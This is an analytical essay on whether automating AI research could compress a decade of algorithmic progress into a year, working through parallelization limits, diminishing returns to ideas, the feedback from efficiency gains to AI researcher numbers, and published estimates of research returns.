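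Even perfect communication would not let researchers perform dependent steps at the same time. If the design of one experiment depends on the result of another, researchers must wait for that result, even if they all learn it at once. Perfect communication would also not increase the number of good projects. More capable researchers might find better projects, but that gain would come from their ability, so it would help a small team too.

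Aschenbrenner also uses the example of Alec Radford, an exceptionally productive OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner believes almost anyone at the company would agree that ten Radfords, let alone a million working at 10 or 100 times human speed, could quickly solve many of its problems. The claim about ten is easy to accept, because a laboratory has plenty of important problems for ten outstanding people to divide, but it provides much less evidence about how much the last 900,000 of a million would add.

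### A ceiling instead of an exponent

In the standard equation, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, however low λ is. Trammell considers this implausible because, as his robot factory illustrates, some work takes a minimum amount of time with a given set of tools. He therefore adds another quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing work, doing it simultaneously and combining the results. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

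In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs themselves or the technology for using them in parallel. If P is the largest effort that current methods can absorb, one simple way to write this is

useful research effort = min(R, P)

Extra researchers speed up progress at the rate λ describes only up to P. Beyond P, they add nothing until someone improves the methods. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers could use at most 100,000. A million-fold increase would then have the same effect as a hundredfold one, and at λ = 0.5 progress would become 10 times as fast instead of 1,000 times.

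Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If he is right, historical data describe only what happens below the ceiling, and even a perfect estimate of λ wouldn't show where the ceiling is. Aschenbrenner guesses that the relevant staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold in four years, from tens of people to hundreds. An exponent fitted to a tenfold increase can't be relied on to hold across a million-fold one.

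For AI research, Trammell identifies two main sources of the ceiling. The first is what he calls the serial depth of experiments. Some of the calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes faster chips or other technical advances. The second is that researchers have to coordinate their work. He expects a large one-time rise in the number who can usefully work together when machines replace people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs. He adds that the number would still be finite, and that raising it further is itself a research problem.

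As better AI keeps enlarging the automated workforce, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three possibilities:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard model's conclusions hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer to do so.
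- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

Aschenbrenner's claim could hold under even the least favourable of these, because it requires only one year at ten times the present pace, not endless acceleration. It depends on how high the ceiling is when automation arrives. For copies alone to produce a tenfold speed-up, the ceiling must be at least 10^(1/λ) times the present research effort, which is 27 times at λ = 0.7, 100 times at λ = 0.5 and about 2,150 times at λ = 0.3. A laboratory with 300 researchers would have to find distinct, useful work for about 8,000, 30,000 or 650,000 copies respectively. Faster thinking would lower these numbers, and limited computing power would raise them.

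Trammell doesn't estimate the ceiling, and says that researchers have barely studied how quickly it rises. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. The results would show when additional agents begin to duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way, and to what extent better coordination tools can postpone that point. He also suggests examining the history of improvements to NanoGPT. Improvements that work independently could have come from separate teams at the same time, whereas those that help only in combination probably had to come one after another.

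## Why each gain costs more effort than the last

The number of researchers sets the starting pace of progress, which then slows as they use up the easiest improvements. Tadepalli gives two examples of improvements that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and adopting Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data. Researchers can't discover these again, and the remaining improvements take more work to find.

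Aschenbrenner accepts in *Situational Awareness* that every order of magnitude (OOM) of progress takes more research effort than the one before. How much more depends on the idea-difficulty exponent β, and economists have spent decades trying to measure its equivalent in other fields.

### Measuring the productivity of research

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. They defined research productivity as

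research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers improve a product by 10% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to improve it by the same 10%, research productivity has halved.

Research budgets pay for equipment as well as people, so a headcount would miss part of the effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* instead divides research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the budget could have hired. Bui (2025), a set of slides with the same title, explains this method and reproduces the article's tables.

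The main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. By 2014, maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, according to the American Economic Association's summary *A dearth of ideas* (2020). At that rate, it halves about every ten years.

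The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted and how its output is measured. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall. A narrow count of the industry's research, combined with a different measure of output, gives a 5-fold fall. Every version in the article's table shows a decline.

Other fields show the same pattern less consistently. Research effort on corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell 52-fold. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because growth in corn yields also slowed. If crop protection research is included, effort rose about 5-fold and productivity fell 12-fold. By that broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

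In medicine, the team measured output as the years of life saved by lower death rates, and effort as the number of publications or clinical trials. The productivity of breast cancer research fell 8-fold when effort was measured by publications and 23-fold when it was measured by clinical trials. For cancer as a whole, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. Bui asks whether this rise and fall is normal for new technologies. If it is, research productivity in a field as young as language modelling might not have started to decline.

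### What β adds

The law of motion turns these findings into a single number. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1), research productivity equals

δ · A^(−β)

Research productivity falls by a factor of 2^β each time the technology doubles. β is therefore roughly the rate at which productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For computer chips, this is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2, so each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

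Across the American economy, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while technology improved by only about 1.5% a year, which puts β above 3. At that value, each doubling of the economy's productivity takes roughly ten times as many researchers as the last. Chip research lost productivity faster each year than research in general, but it achieved far more doublings in that time, so each doubling required a much smaller increase in effort.

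These estimates of β assume λ = 1, but the returns to research effort, r, don't depend on that assumption. For chips, r is about 5, meaning density doubled about five times for every doubling of the research workforce. For the whole economy, r is about 0.3. Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but if algorithms behaved like chips, the difficulty would grow slowly enough to allow a very large acceleration.

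### Disputes over the evidence

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on an early version of the article, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings since the early 1970s, chips were about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first, so the commentary argues that needing about 25 times as many researchers is unsurprising. It also argues against treating exponential growth as the normal case.

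This is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't change the calculation for AI. Aschenbrenner's claim is about orders of magnitude, so the relevant measure is the effort needed for another tenfold improvement, however large that improvement is in absolute terms.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched US patents to census records of American firms and studied separately how much research it takes to produce a patent and how much growth follows from one. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm spent 10% more on research, it obtained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker stayed fairly steady, but the growth that firms achieved for reasons unrelated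 to their own patents declined.

Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas held growth back, possibly regulation, market structure or weaker benefits from other firms' discoveries. They also criticise how Bloom and colleagues infer β. An economist who attributes the whole gap between research effort and growth to the difficulty of finding ideas can always choose a β that fits, but will need a different one for each industry and period.

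Their results conflict less with the chip estimate (β of 0.2) than with the whole-economy estimate (β above 3). In the law of motion with λ = 1, the absolute quantity of new technology per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β). When β is 0.2, that quantity rises as technology advances, even though percentage growth per researcher falls. If patents measure additions to technology, patents per dollar should rise for any β below 1, and such a rise is hard to reconcile with a β above 3.

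Algorithmic efficiency, like chip density, measures technology more directly than economic growth does, so regulation and market structure are less likely to distort it. The criticism of how economists infer β still applies, because an estimate of β for algorithms also reflects the effect of anything the analyst leaves out, such as growth in computing power.

### Would automation only sustain the present pace?

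If each gain takes more effort than the last, a laboratory has to keep hiring just to maintain its rate of progress. One objection to Aschenbrenner's argument is that automated researchers would only maintain the current rate. A few hundred people can sustain 0.5 orders of magnitude of progress a year today, but sustaining the same rate later might take 100 million automated researchers.

Aschenbrenner replies with a rough calculation.

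1. At 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithms become 100 times as efficient in four years.
2. Over four years, research effort at a leading laboratory, adjusted for the quality of the researchers, grew much less than 100-fold. His guess is about 10-fold.
3. Progress did not slow down during that time, so growth of about that size was enough to sustain it.
4. Sustaining it for another four years might therefore take thousands of researchers.
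5. Automation would supply 100 million, which is vastly more than the laboratory would need to keep up the old pace.

He calls it a bizarre "knife-edge" assumption that automation would increase research effort by exactly the amount needed to keep progress constant. The two quantities are unrelated, because the size of the automated workforce depends on how many chips a company owns and how efficiently its models run, while the effort needed to sustain progress depends on how quickly researchers exhaust good ideas.

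The law of motion supports him about the start of the process. When the workforce first jumps, algorithms are no better than they were the day before, so ideas are no harder to find. Progress must speed up if extra researchers contribute anything at all. As efficiency rises, the pace falls, and with a workforce that stays at N times its old size it returns to the old pace when

A/A₀ = N^r

where A₀ is efficiency at the moment of the jump. Expressed in OOMs, the gain at that point is r times the logarithm (base 10) of N. The cancellation that Aschenbrenner calls a knife-edge does eventually happen, but only after a period of faster progress. The objection is important only if that period is short or the gain during it is small.

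His own figures imply that r = 2, because efficiency rose by two orders of magnitude (OOMs) while effort rose by one. A workforce a million times larger would then gain 12 OOMs of efficiency before progress slowed to the old pace, and one a hundred times larger would gain 4.

### Testing the figures

The estimate of research effort is the weaker of the two inputs. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, a rate that would compound to about 28-fold over four years. If that growth represents research effort, r falls from 2 to about 1.4. A million-fold larger workforce would then gain about 8 OOMs, rather than 12, before progress returned to its old pace, and a hundredfold larger one would gain about 2.8 rather than 4.

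Headcount is a poor measure of research effort and could overstate or understate its growth. OpenAI's total includes people who sell and support its products, so the number working on algorithms may have grown more slowly. Nobody has measured how the quality of researchers changed. Effort grows more slowly than headcount if a company starts with exceptional people and then hires more ordinary ones, but faster if its fame attracts better people. OpenAI also uses discoveries made elsewhere, so if research at universities and other companies grew more slowly than its own staff, the total effort behind its progress did too.

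Bloom and colleagues' method would probably give a higher figure than a headcount does. They measured research effort by dividing all research spending by a wage, so spending on computing power for experiments would count, and that spending has grown even faster than OpenAI's staff.

The 100-fold gain in efficiency is also uncertain. If efficiency had risen by only 0.27 OOMs a year, Forethought's figure for training at a constant scale, the gain over four years would be about 12-fold. With a 28-fold increase in staff, r would then be about 0.75, and each tenfold gain would take more than a tenfold increase in effort. If efficiency had risen by 1 OOM a year, r would be about 2.8. The four-year comparison therefore can't establish whether r is above or below 1, which matters greatly for whether progress could sustain itself.

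It is good enough to answer the narrower objection. Even with r at 0.75, a workforce a million times larger would gain 4.5 orders of magnitude before slowing to today's pace. A workforce 100 times larger would gain only 1.5, so Aschenbrenner's reply depends heavily on the size of the workforce he assumes.

### A higher level without permanently faster growth

Another objection is that progress would speed up only briefly. Part of Aschenbrenner's answer is that a large enough one-time increase in research effort would be sufficient to fit a decade of progress into a year. He borrows a distinction from growth economics between a growth effect, which permanently raises the rate of progress, and a level effect, which lifts technology above the path it would have followed before the growth rate returns to normal.

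His example is a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of its output. Semi-endogenous growth theory predicts that the country would grow much faster for decades before diminishing returns brought growth back to its old rate.

In estimates for the American economy, with λ = 1 and β slightly above 3, a twentyfold increase in research effort would eventually make the economy about two and a half times as productive as it would otherwise have been, which equals roughly 60 years of progress at 1.5% a year. Diminishing returns are severe in this example, but the gain is still large because the increase in effort is large.

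For AI, the equivalent gain from multiplying the workforce by N is N^r. With r = 0.8, a million-fold larger workforce would gain 4.8 OOMs before progress slowed to its old pace. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that progress can advance several OOMs without the process sustaining itself. But he also needs most of the gain to arrive within a year, and we can't infer how long a level effect takes from its size.

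### One year with a fixed workforce

To find the gain after a given time, Tadepalli integrates the law of motion. If research effort jumps to N times its old value and stays there, the result simplifies to

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + β · g · N^λ · t

- g is the rate of progress before automation, here 1.15 a year, which is 0.5 OOMs expressed in natural logarithms.
- t is the time since the jump, in years.

If the workforce is 100 times larger, with λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, then β is about 0.417 and the workforce starts at 10 times the old pace. After one year, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.417 × 1.15 × 10, or about 5.8. Raising that to the power 1/β (2.4) gives a 68-fold gain in efficiency, or 1.8 OOMs.

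The table below repeats this calculation for other values of r, keeping λ at 0.5. The results are illustrations calculated from the formula, not published forecasts. The first row uses the r implied by Aschenbrenner's figures, and the other two use values on either side of 1.

| r | OOMs in a year, 100-fold workforce | 1,000-fold | Million-fold | Workforce needed for 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
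| 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 3,400 times larger |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 63,000 times larger |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 million times larger |

With a million times as many researchers, the level effect alone is close to or above five OOMs in every row. A thousandfold increase, which is nearer the lower end of recent estimates, produces between 2.2 and 4 OOMs in a year. That would still equal four to eight years of progress at the old rate.

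A workforce a hundred times larger starts at ten times the old pace, but its pace drops during the year, so it produces less than ten times the old annual gain. In one year it makes exactly as much progress as the present staff would make in ten years if the staff never grew. When r = 1.2, that is only 1.8 OOMs, because the historical rate of five OOMs a decade depended on laboratories continually hiring more people. "Ten years of progress in one" can therefore mean matching ten years of work by a staff of constant size, for which a starting speed-up of ten is enough, or matching ten years at the historical trend, which takes an average speed-up of ten.

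This exposes a weakness in Aschenbrenner's claim that a tenfold speed-up is conservative. If a shortage of computing power or a severe parallel penalty limited a million-fold larger workforce to ten times the old pace at the start (λ = 1/6), the same formula would give 3.0 OOMs in the first year with r = 1.2, and 2.5 with r = 0.8. To gain five OOMs, the workforce would have to start well above ten times the old pace, or something would have to keep the pace from falling.

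Less extreme changes in λ have a smaller effect. With r at 1.2 and a million-fold workforce, the gain is 5.1 OOMs when λ is 0.3 and 6.9 when λ is 0.7. A higher λ makes early progress faster, but with r held constant it also means a higher β, so progress then slows more quickly.

The formula becomes unrealistic over short periods. In the million-fold case with r = 1.2, half of the year's 6.4 OOMs would arrive in the first 16 days, before researchers could have run and learned from many large experiments. By the end of the year, the pace would be only about twice what it was before automation. Early delays would therefore reduce the year's total by less than the early pace suggests. If nothing happened in the first six months, the remaining six would still yield about 5.7 OOMs.

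The calculation also keeps the workforce fixed for the whole year. In practice the workforce would grow, because as AI models became more efficient to run, the laboratory could run more automated researchers on the same chips.

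## The feedback from better algorithms to more researchers

If a laboratory's researchers are copies of an AI model, every gain they make in the model's efficiency lets the laboratory run more copies, which then look for further gains. A laboratory with a million automated researchers could run two million on the same chips if it halved the computation each one used. Better training methods also help, because they let the laboratory train a more able researcher with the same computation.

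Feedback of this kind is common in technology. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that this might not happen if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. The outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the amount of research needed for each new improvement.

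### A toy model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this contest with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips initially runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can then run two researchers, which together write two papers a month. Improvements let the chips run more researchers but don't make any researcher more capable or productive. The pace of later progress depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

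| Papers needed for each doubling | First three doublings, in papers | Researchers at work | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many as the last | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2 times as many | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the top row, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. Progress continues but keeps slowing down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before. They call this a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps accelerating AI progress while hardware stays fixed.

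The infinite series of doubling times in the bottom row sums to 8 months, so efficiency in the model rises without limit as the 8-month mark approaches. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Such a model could still describe progress well across many orders of magnitude (OOMs) before progress reached a physical limit.

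### Why the threshold is r = 1

The law of motion gives the same result in general form. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* supposes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort is proportional to efficiency:

R = c · A

where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the law of motion gives

dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

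Dividing both sides by A shows that the proportional rate of progress varies with A^(λ−β). Each time efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down, and if r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

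Aschenbrenner makes this argument in words in Situational Awareness. If algorithms become 100 times as efficient, the same chips supply 100 times as much automated research effort, and he thinks the next hundredfold gain would need less than that. His figures imply an r of 2, which is well above the threshold of 1, although published estimates for different kinds of software fall on both sides of it.

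### How fast the pace changes

Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. They guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two at first, and they work through the one-month case.

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The second takes 41 days, the third 55, the fourth 74 and the fifth 100. AI software improves about 30-fold, or 1.5 OOMs, in a little under a year, and much more slowly after that. They think this first-year gain might match the present annual improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined, but they stress that the comparison is very rough.

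With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r stayed at 3, the infinite series of doublings would take about 12 weeks. Five OOMs, or about 17 doublings, would therefore take less than three months.

Both illustrations set λ = 1, which leaves out the parallel penalty. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.5 and the same values of r, each doubling in the fizzle would take 16% longer than the last instead of 35% longer, and each doubling in the explosion would take 79% as long as the last instead of 63%. A parallel penalty therefore makes both the fizzle and the explosion more gradual, but does not turn one into the other.

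### One year with a growing workforce

With a workforce that jumps to N times its old size and then grows in proportion to efficiency, the law of motion integrates to

(A/A₀)^(β−λ) = 1 + (β − λ) · g · N^λ · t

for any r other than 1, with g (1.15 a year) and t defined as before.

Suppose the workforce is a hundred times larger, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, so β is 0.625. After one year, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.125 × 1.15 × 10, or about 2.44. Raising that to the power of 8 (1/0.125) gives a gain of roughly 1,250-fold, or 3.1 OOMs, compared with 1.5 OOMs without feedback. At r = 1.2, the same workforce would gain five OOMs in about eight months with feedback, but only 1.8 OOMs in the whole year without it.

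The table extends the calculation, keeping λ at 0.5. These are again illustrations worked out from the formula, not published forecasts.

| r | Time to 5 OOMs, 100-fold workforce | 1,000-fold | Million-fold | Starting workforce needed for 5 OOMs in a year | The same without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 months | 5 weeks | 1 day | 11 times larger | 3,400 times |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 2.4 months | 2 days | 41 times | 63,000 times |
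| 1.0 | 12 months | 4 months | 4 days | 100 times | 300,000 times |
| 0.8 | 27 months | 8 months | 8 days | 500 times | 3.4 million times |

Feedback makes Aschenbrenner's claim much less dependent on his estimate of 100 million researchers. At r = 0.8, a laboratory that now employs 300 people would need the equivalent of 150,000, compared with about a billion without feedback. A more severe parallel penalty would raise the requirement. With λ at 0.3, the starting workforce would need to be about 180 times larger at r = 2, rising to 10,000 times larger at r = 0.8.

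The million-fold column is not believable, and it shows the kind of overnight explosion that Aschenbrenner himself rejects. The formula leaves out the time and computing power that experiments and training runs need. Epoch AI likewise warns that a model in which thinking alone drives progress will overstate the case for an explosion if progress also depends on experiments and better software does little to reduce the resources they need.

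The formula also fails in the hundredfold case, though later. At r = 1.2, it gives infinite efficiency after about twelve and a half months. The formula is most useful for comparing assumptions and for the early part of each path, where the workforce and the pace are still within a few orders of magnitude of what researchers have observed.

### Acceleration and a large gain

The value of r determines only whether the pace of progress rises or falls as algorithms improve. Whether progress reaches five OOMs in a year also depends on the starting pace.

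A workforce a thousand times larger with r = 0.8 starts at 32 times the old pace and slows down from the first day. By the end of the year, it is working at less than 6 times the old pace, but it has gained about 6 OOMs. In this case, Aschenbrenner's claim would be true without any self-sustaining acceleration.

By contrast, with a tenfold workforce and r = 1.2, progress starts at about 3 times the old pace and keeps accelerating, but it totals only 1.9 OOMs in the first year and takes two years to reach five. This would be a software intelligence explosion by Eth and Davidson's definition, but it would be too slow at first to compress a decade into a year.

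Aschenbrenner's figure is a tenfold speed-up. A workforce that starts at exactly ten times the old pace gains five OOMs in a year if r is exactly 1, because its pace then stays constant. To gain the same amount in a year, it would have to start at about 22 times the old pace if r is 0.8, or about 6 times if r is 1.2. The tenfold figure is therefore conservative only if r is at least 1 or the true starting speed-up is well above ten.

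r doesn't have to stay constant either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and automated researchers can improve only one. They can then cut the total by at most half, however efficient they make that process. A spurt could still produce five OOMs if the parts that AI can improve account for nearly all of the computation, but an r above 1 at the start doesn't guarantee that acceleration will last that long.

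### Counting better researchers as extra copies

All these calculations treat a gain in algorithmic efficiency as an equal gain in the number of researchers. In practice, a developer can use a better method to make a model cheaper to run or more capable. Forethought contrasts OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, with the more capable GPT-4. Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson include both kinds of improvement. They count a gain in capability as one doubling if it raises the total cognitive output of AI by as much as running twice as many copies would.

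Ord objects that a model built on numbers of copies describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out the growth of intelligence itself. He suggests that such a model may give a lower bound, because a developer could also direct research towards making the AI smarter, and would presumably choose the best mix of more copies and smarter AI.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a rough exchange rate. It writes the effective number of AI researchers as

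K · C^γ

where K is the computing power used to run them, C is their capability and γ (gamma) measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Combining its figures for γ with its estimate of how capability responds to training computation implies that a doubling of training efficiency, if the developer uses it to build a better model, is worth between one and two doublings in the number of copies. On that evidence, one-for-one feedback is a reasonable or even cautious assumption. But the figures for γ are old, and they combine two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

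An exchange rate also can't hold without limit. Tadepalli objects that if it did, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford.

The loop also depends on how efficiently models run, while most measurements of algorithmic progress concern training. If each doubling of training efficiency added only half a doubling to the effective workforce, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli's estimate for inference suggests that training and inference efficiency have improved at similar rates so far, though a laboratory with fixed hardware might not be able to sustain that.

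The loop would also weaken if new methods improved AI only in ever larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only to the extent that training computation has also grown. Automated researchers with fixed hardware could then make many discoveries without increasing their own number or ability. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues supports only a milder version of this dependence.

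### The loop before full automation

The threshold of r = 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, better AI adds less to total research effort, so r has to be higher for acceleration to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the current strength of the loop, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. With r set at about 1, it calculates that each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

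Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when their benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point. The engineers' figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, and their labour is only one input to research. The feedback loop therefore appears too weak to sustain itself at present, although the paper predicts that each point will add more as AI takes over more of the work.

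## Estimates of the returns to research effort

Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Nobody can yet measure r for automated researchers, so the published estimates come from the history of human research on software. Each estimate uses the law of motion to infer r from records of how fast efficiency improved and how fast research effort grew.

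### A ratio of two growth rates

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the law of motion reduces r to a division:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli does this calculation for AI as a whole, measuring growth in log points, where 0.69 a year is a doubling. For efficiency, he averages four published rates, giving half the weight to the fall in the computation needed to run a model (1.17). He splits the other half equally among training efficiency in language models (0.99), training efficiency in image recognition (0.92) and the part of past training gains that did not depend on scale (0.09). The average is 0.92, or a 2.5-fold gain each year. For research effort, he uses the growth of staff at leading laboratories since late 2022, which was 0.86, or 2.4-fold a year.

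0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

At that value, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. Using only the rate for running models gives 1.36, and using only the scale-independent rate gives 0.10. Tadepalli also cites growth of about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the sector, and dividing by that figure instead of the laboratories' own growth gives 4.4. His 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and 56% of his simulated values are above 1. He also warns that the growth rates cover different periods. Three of the four efficiency rates cover roughly a decade from 2012, while the staffing figure covers only the years since ChatGPT.

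### Computer chess

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of estimating r. The crudest is to divide one growth rate by another. Linear regression works well with enough observations. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable, works best when data are abundant. Bayesian inference starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the available data, so it suits fields with very little data.

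Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each improvement raises its Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. The team converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the program by the same amount, which gave a detailed record of efficiency from 2013 to 2024. The team measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks, so the team used statistical models that allow for sudden jumps and random fluctuations as well as steady growth.

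In an article on the study, Epoch AI reports a central estimate of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval is about 0.53 to 1.12, so the chess data suggest a fizzle but don't rule out an explosion. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against runaway progress, provided that AI research resembles work on chess programs. Measuring effort is also complicated, because each test uses computing power as well as a developer's time.

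### Fields with a single data point

For four other fields, the team had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing relevant work, and used Bayesian inference to estimate r. Eth and Davidson list the central values:

- 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4;
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error;
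- 3.5 for satisfiability solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true;
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within a set of limits.

All four estimates are above 1, but none significantly so. Epoch AI describes the method as updating on a single data point, which makes it impossible to check whether the law of motion fits these fields. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four.

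The figures also use different measures of efficiency. The vision figure concerns the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning figure concerns the experience a system needs to learn a task. Neither directly determines how many automated researchers a laboratory could run on its chips.

### Language models

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimate of the returns to research effort was 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

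The language-model estimate is the most relevant to Aschenbrenner's argument, and its interval is the only one that lies entirely above 1. But a count of papers can miss much of the work that goes into training models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and spending on computing power by 1.3. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, because they estimated that it took about that share of research spending. With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, the calculation is

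growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Changing the measure of effort therefore halves the estimate and moves it across the threshold, even before accounting for a year in which computing power stops growing.

| Field | Source | Measure of research effort | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
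| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.1 | above and below 1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.6 | above and below 1 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 3.5 | above and below 1 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
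| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.2–1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | none given |
| AI as a whole | Tadepalli | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

These ten estimates are not all independent of one another. The two vision estimates, for instance, count much of the same research, and Ho has worked on both of the main studies.

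Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump in the workforce.

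The 17-month figure depends on the separate values of λ and β, which average growth rates can't determine. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they never got in one another's way. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 91% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would take almost four years.

### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

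Most of these figures describe training efficiency in a single field, but Aschenbrenner's argument concerns everything that makes AI better at research. Eth and Davidson try to account for this difference. They give the most weight to the vision estimate of 1.4 and add a rough figure for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which implies an r of about 4. They advise particular caution with that figure.

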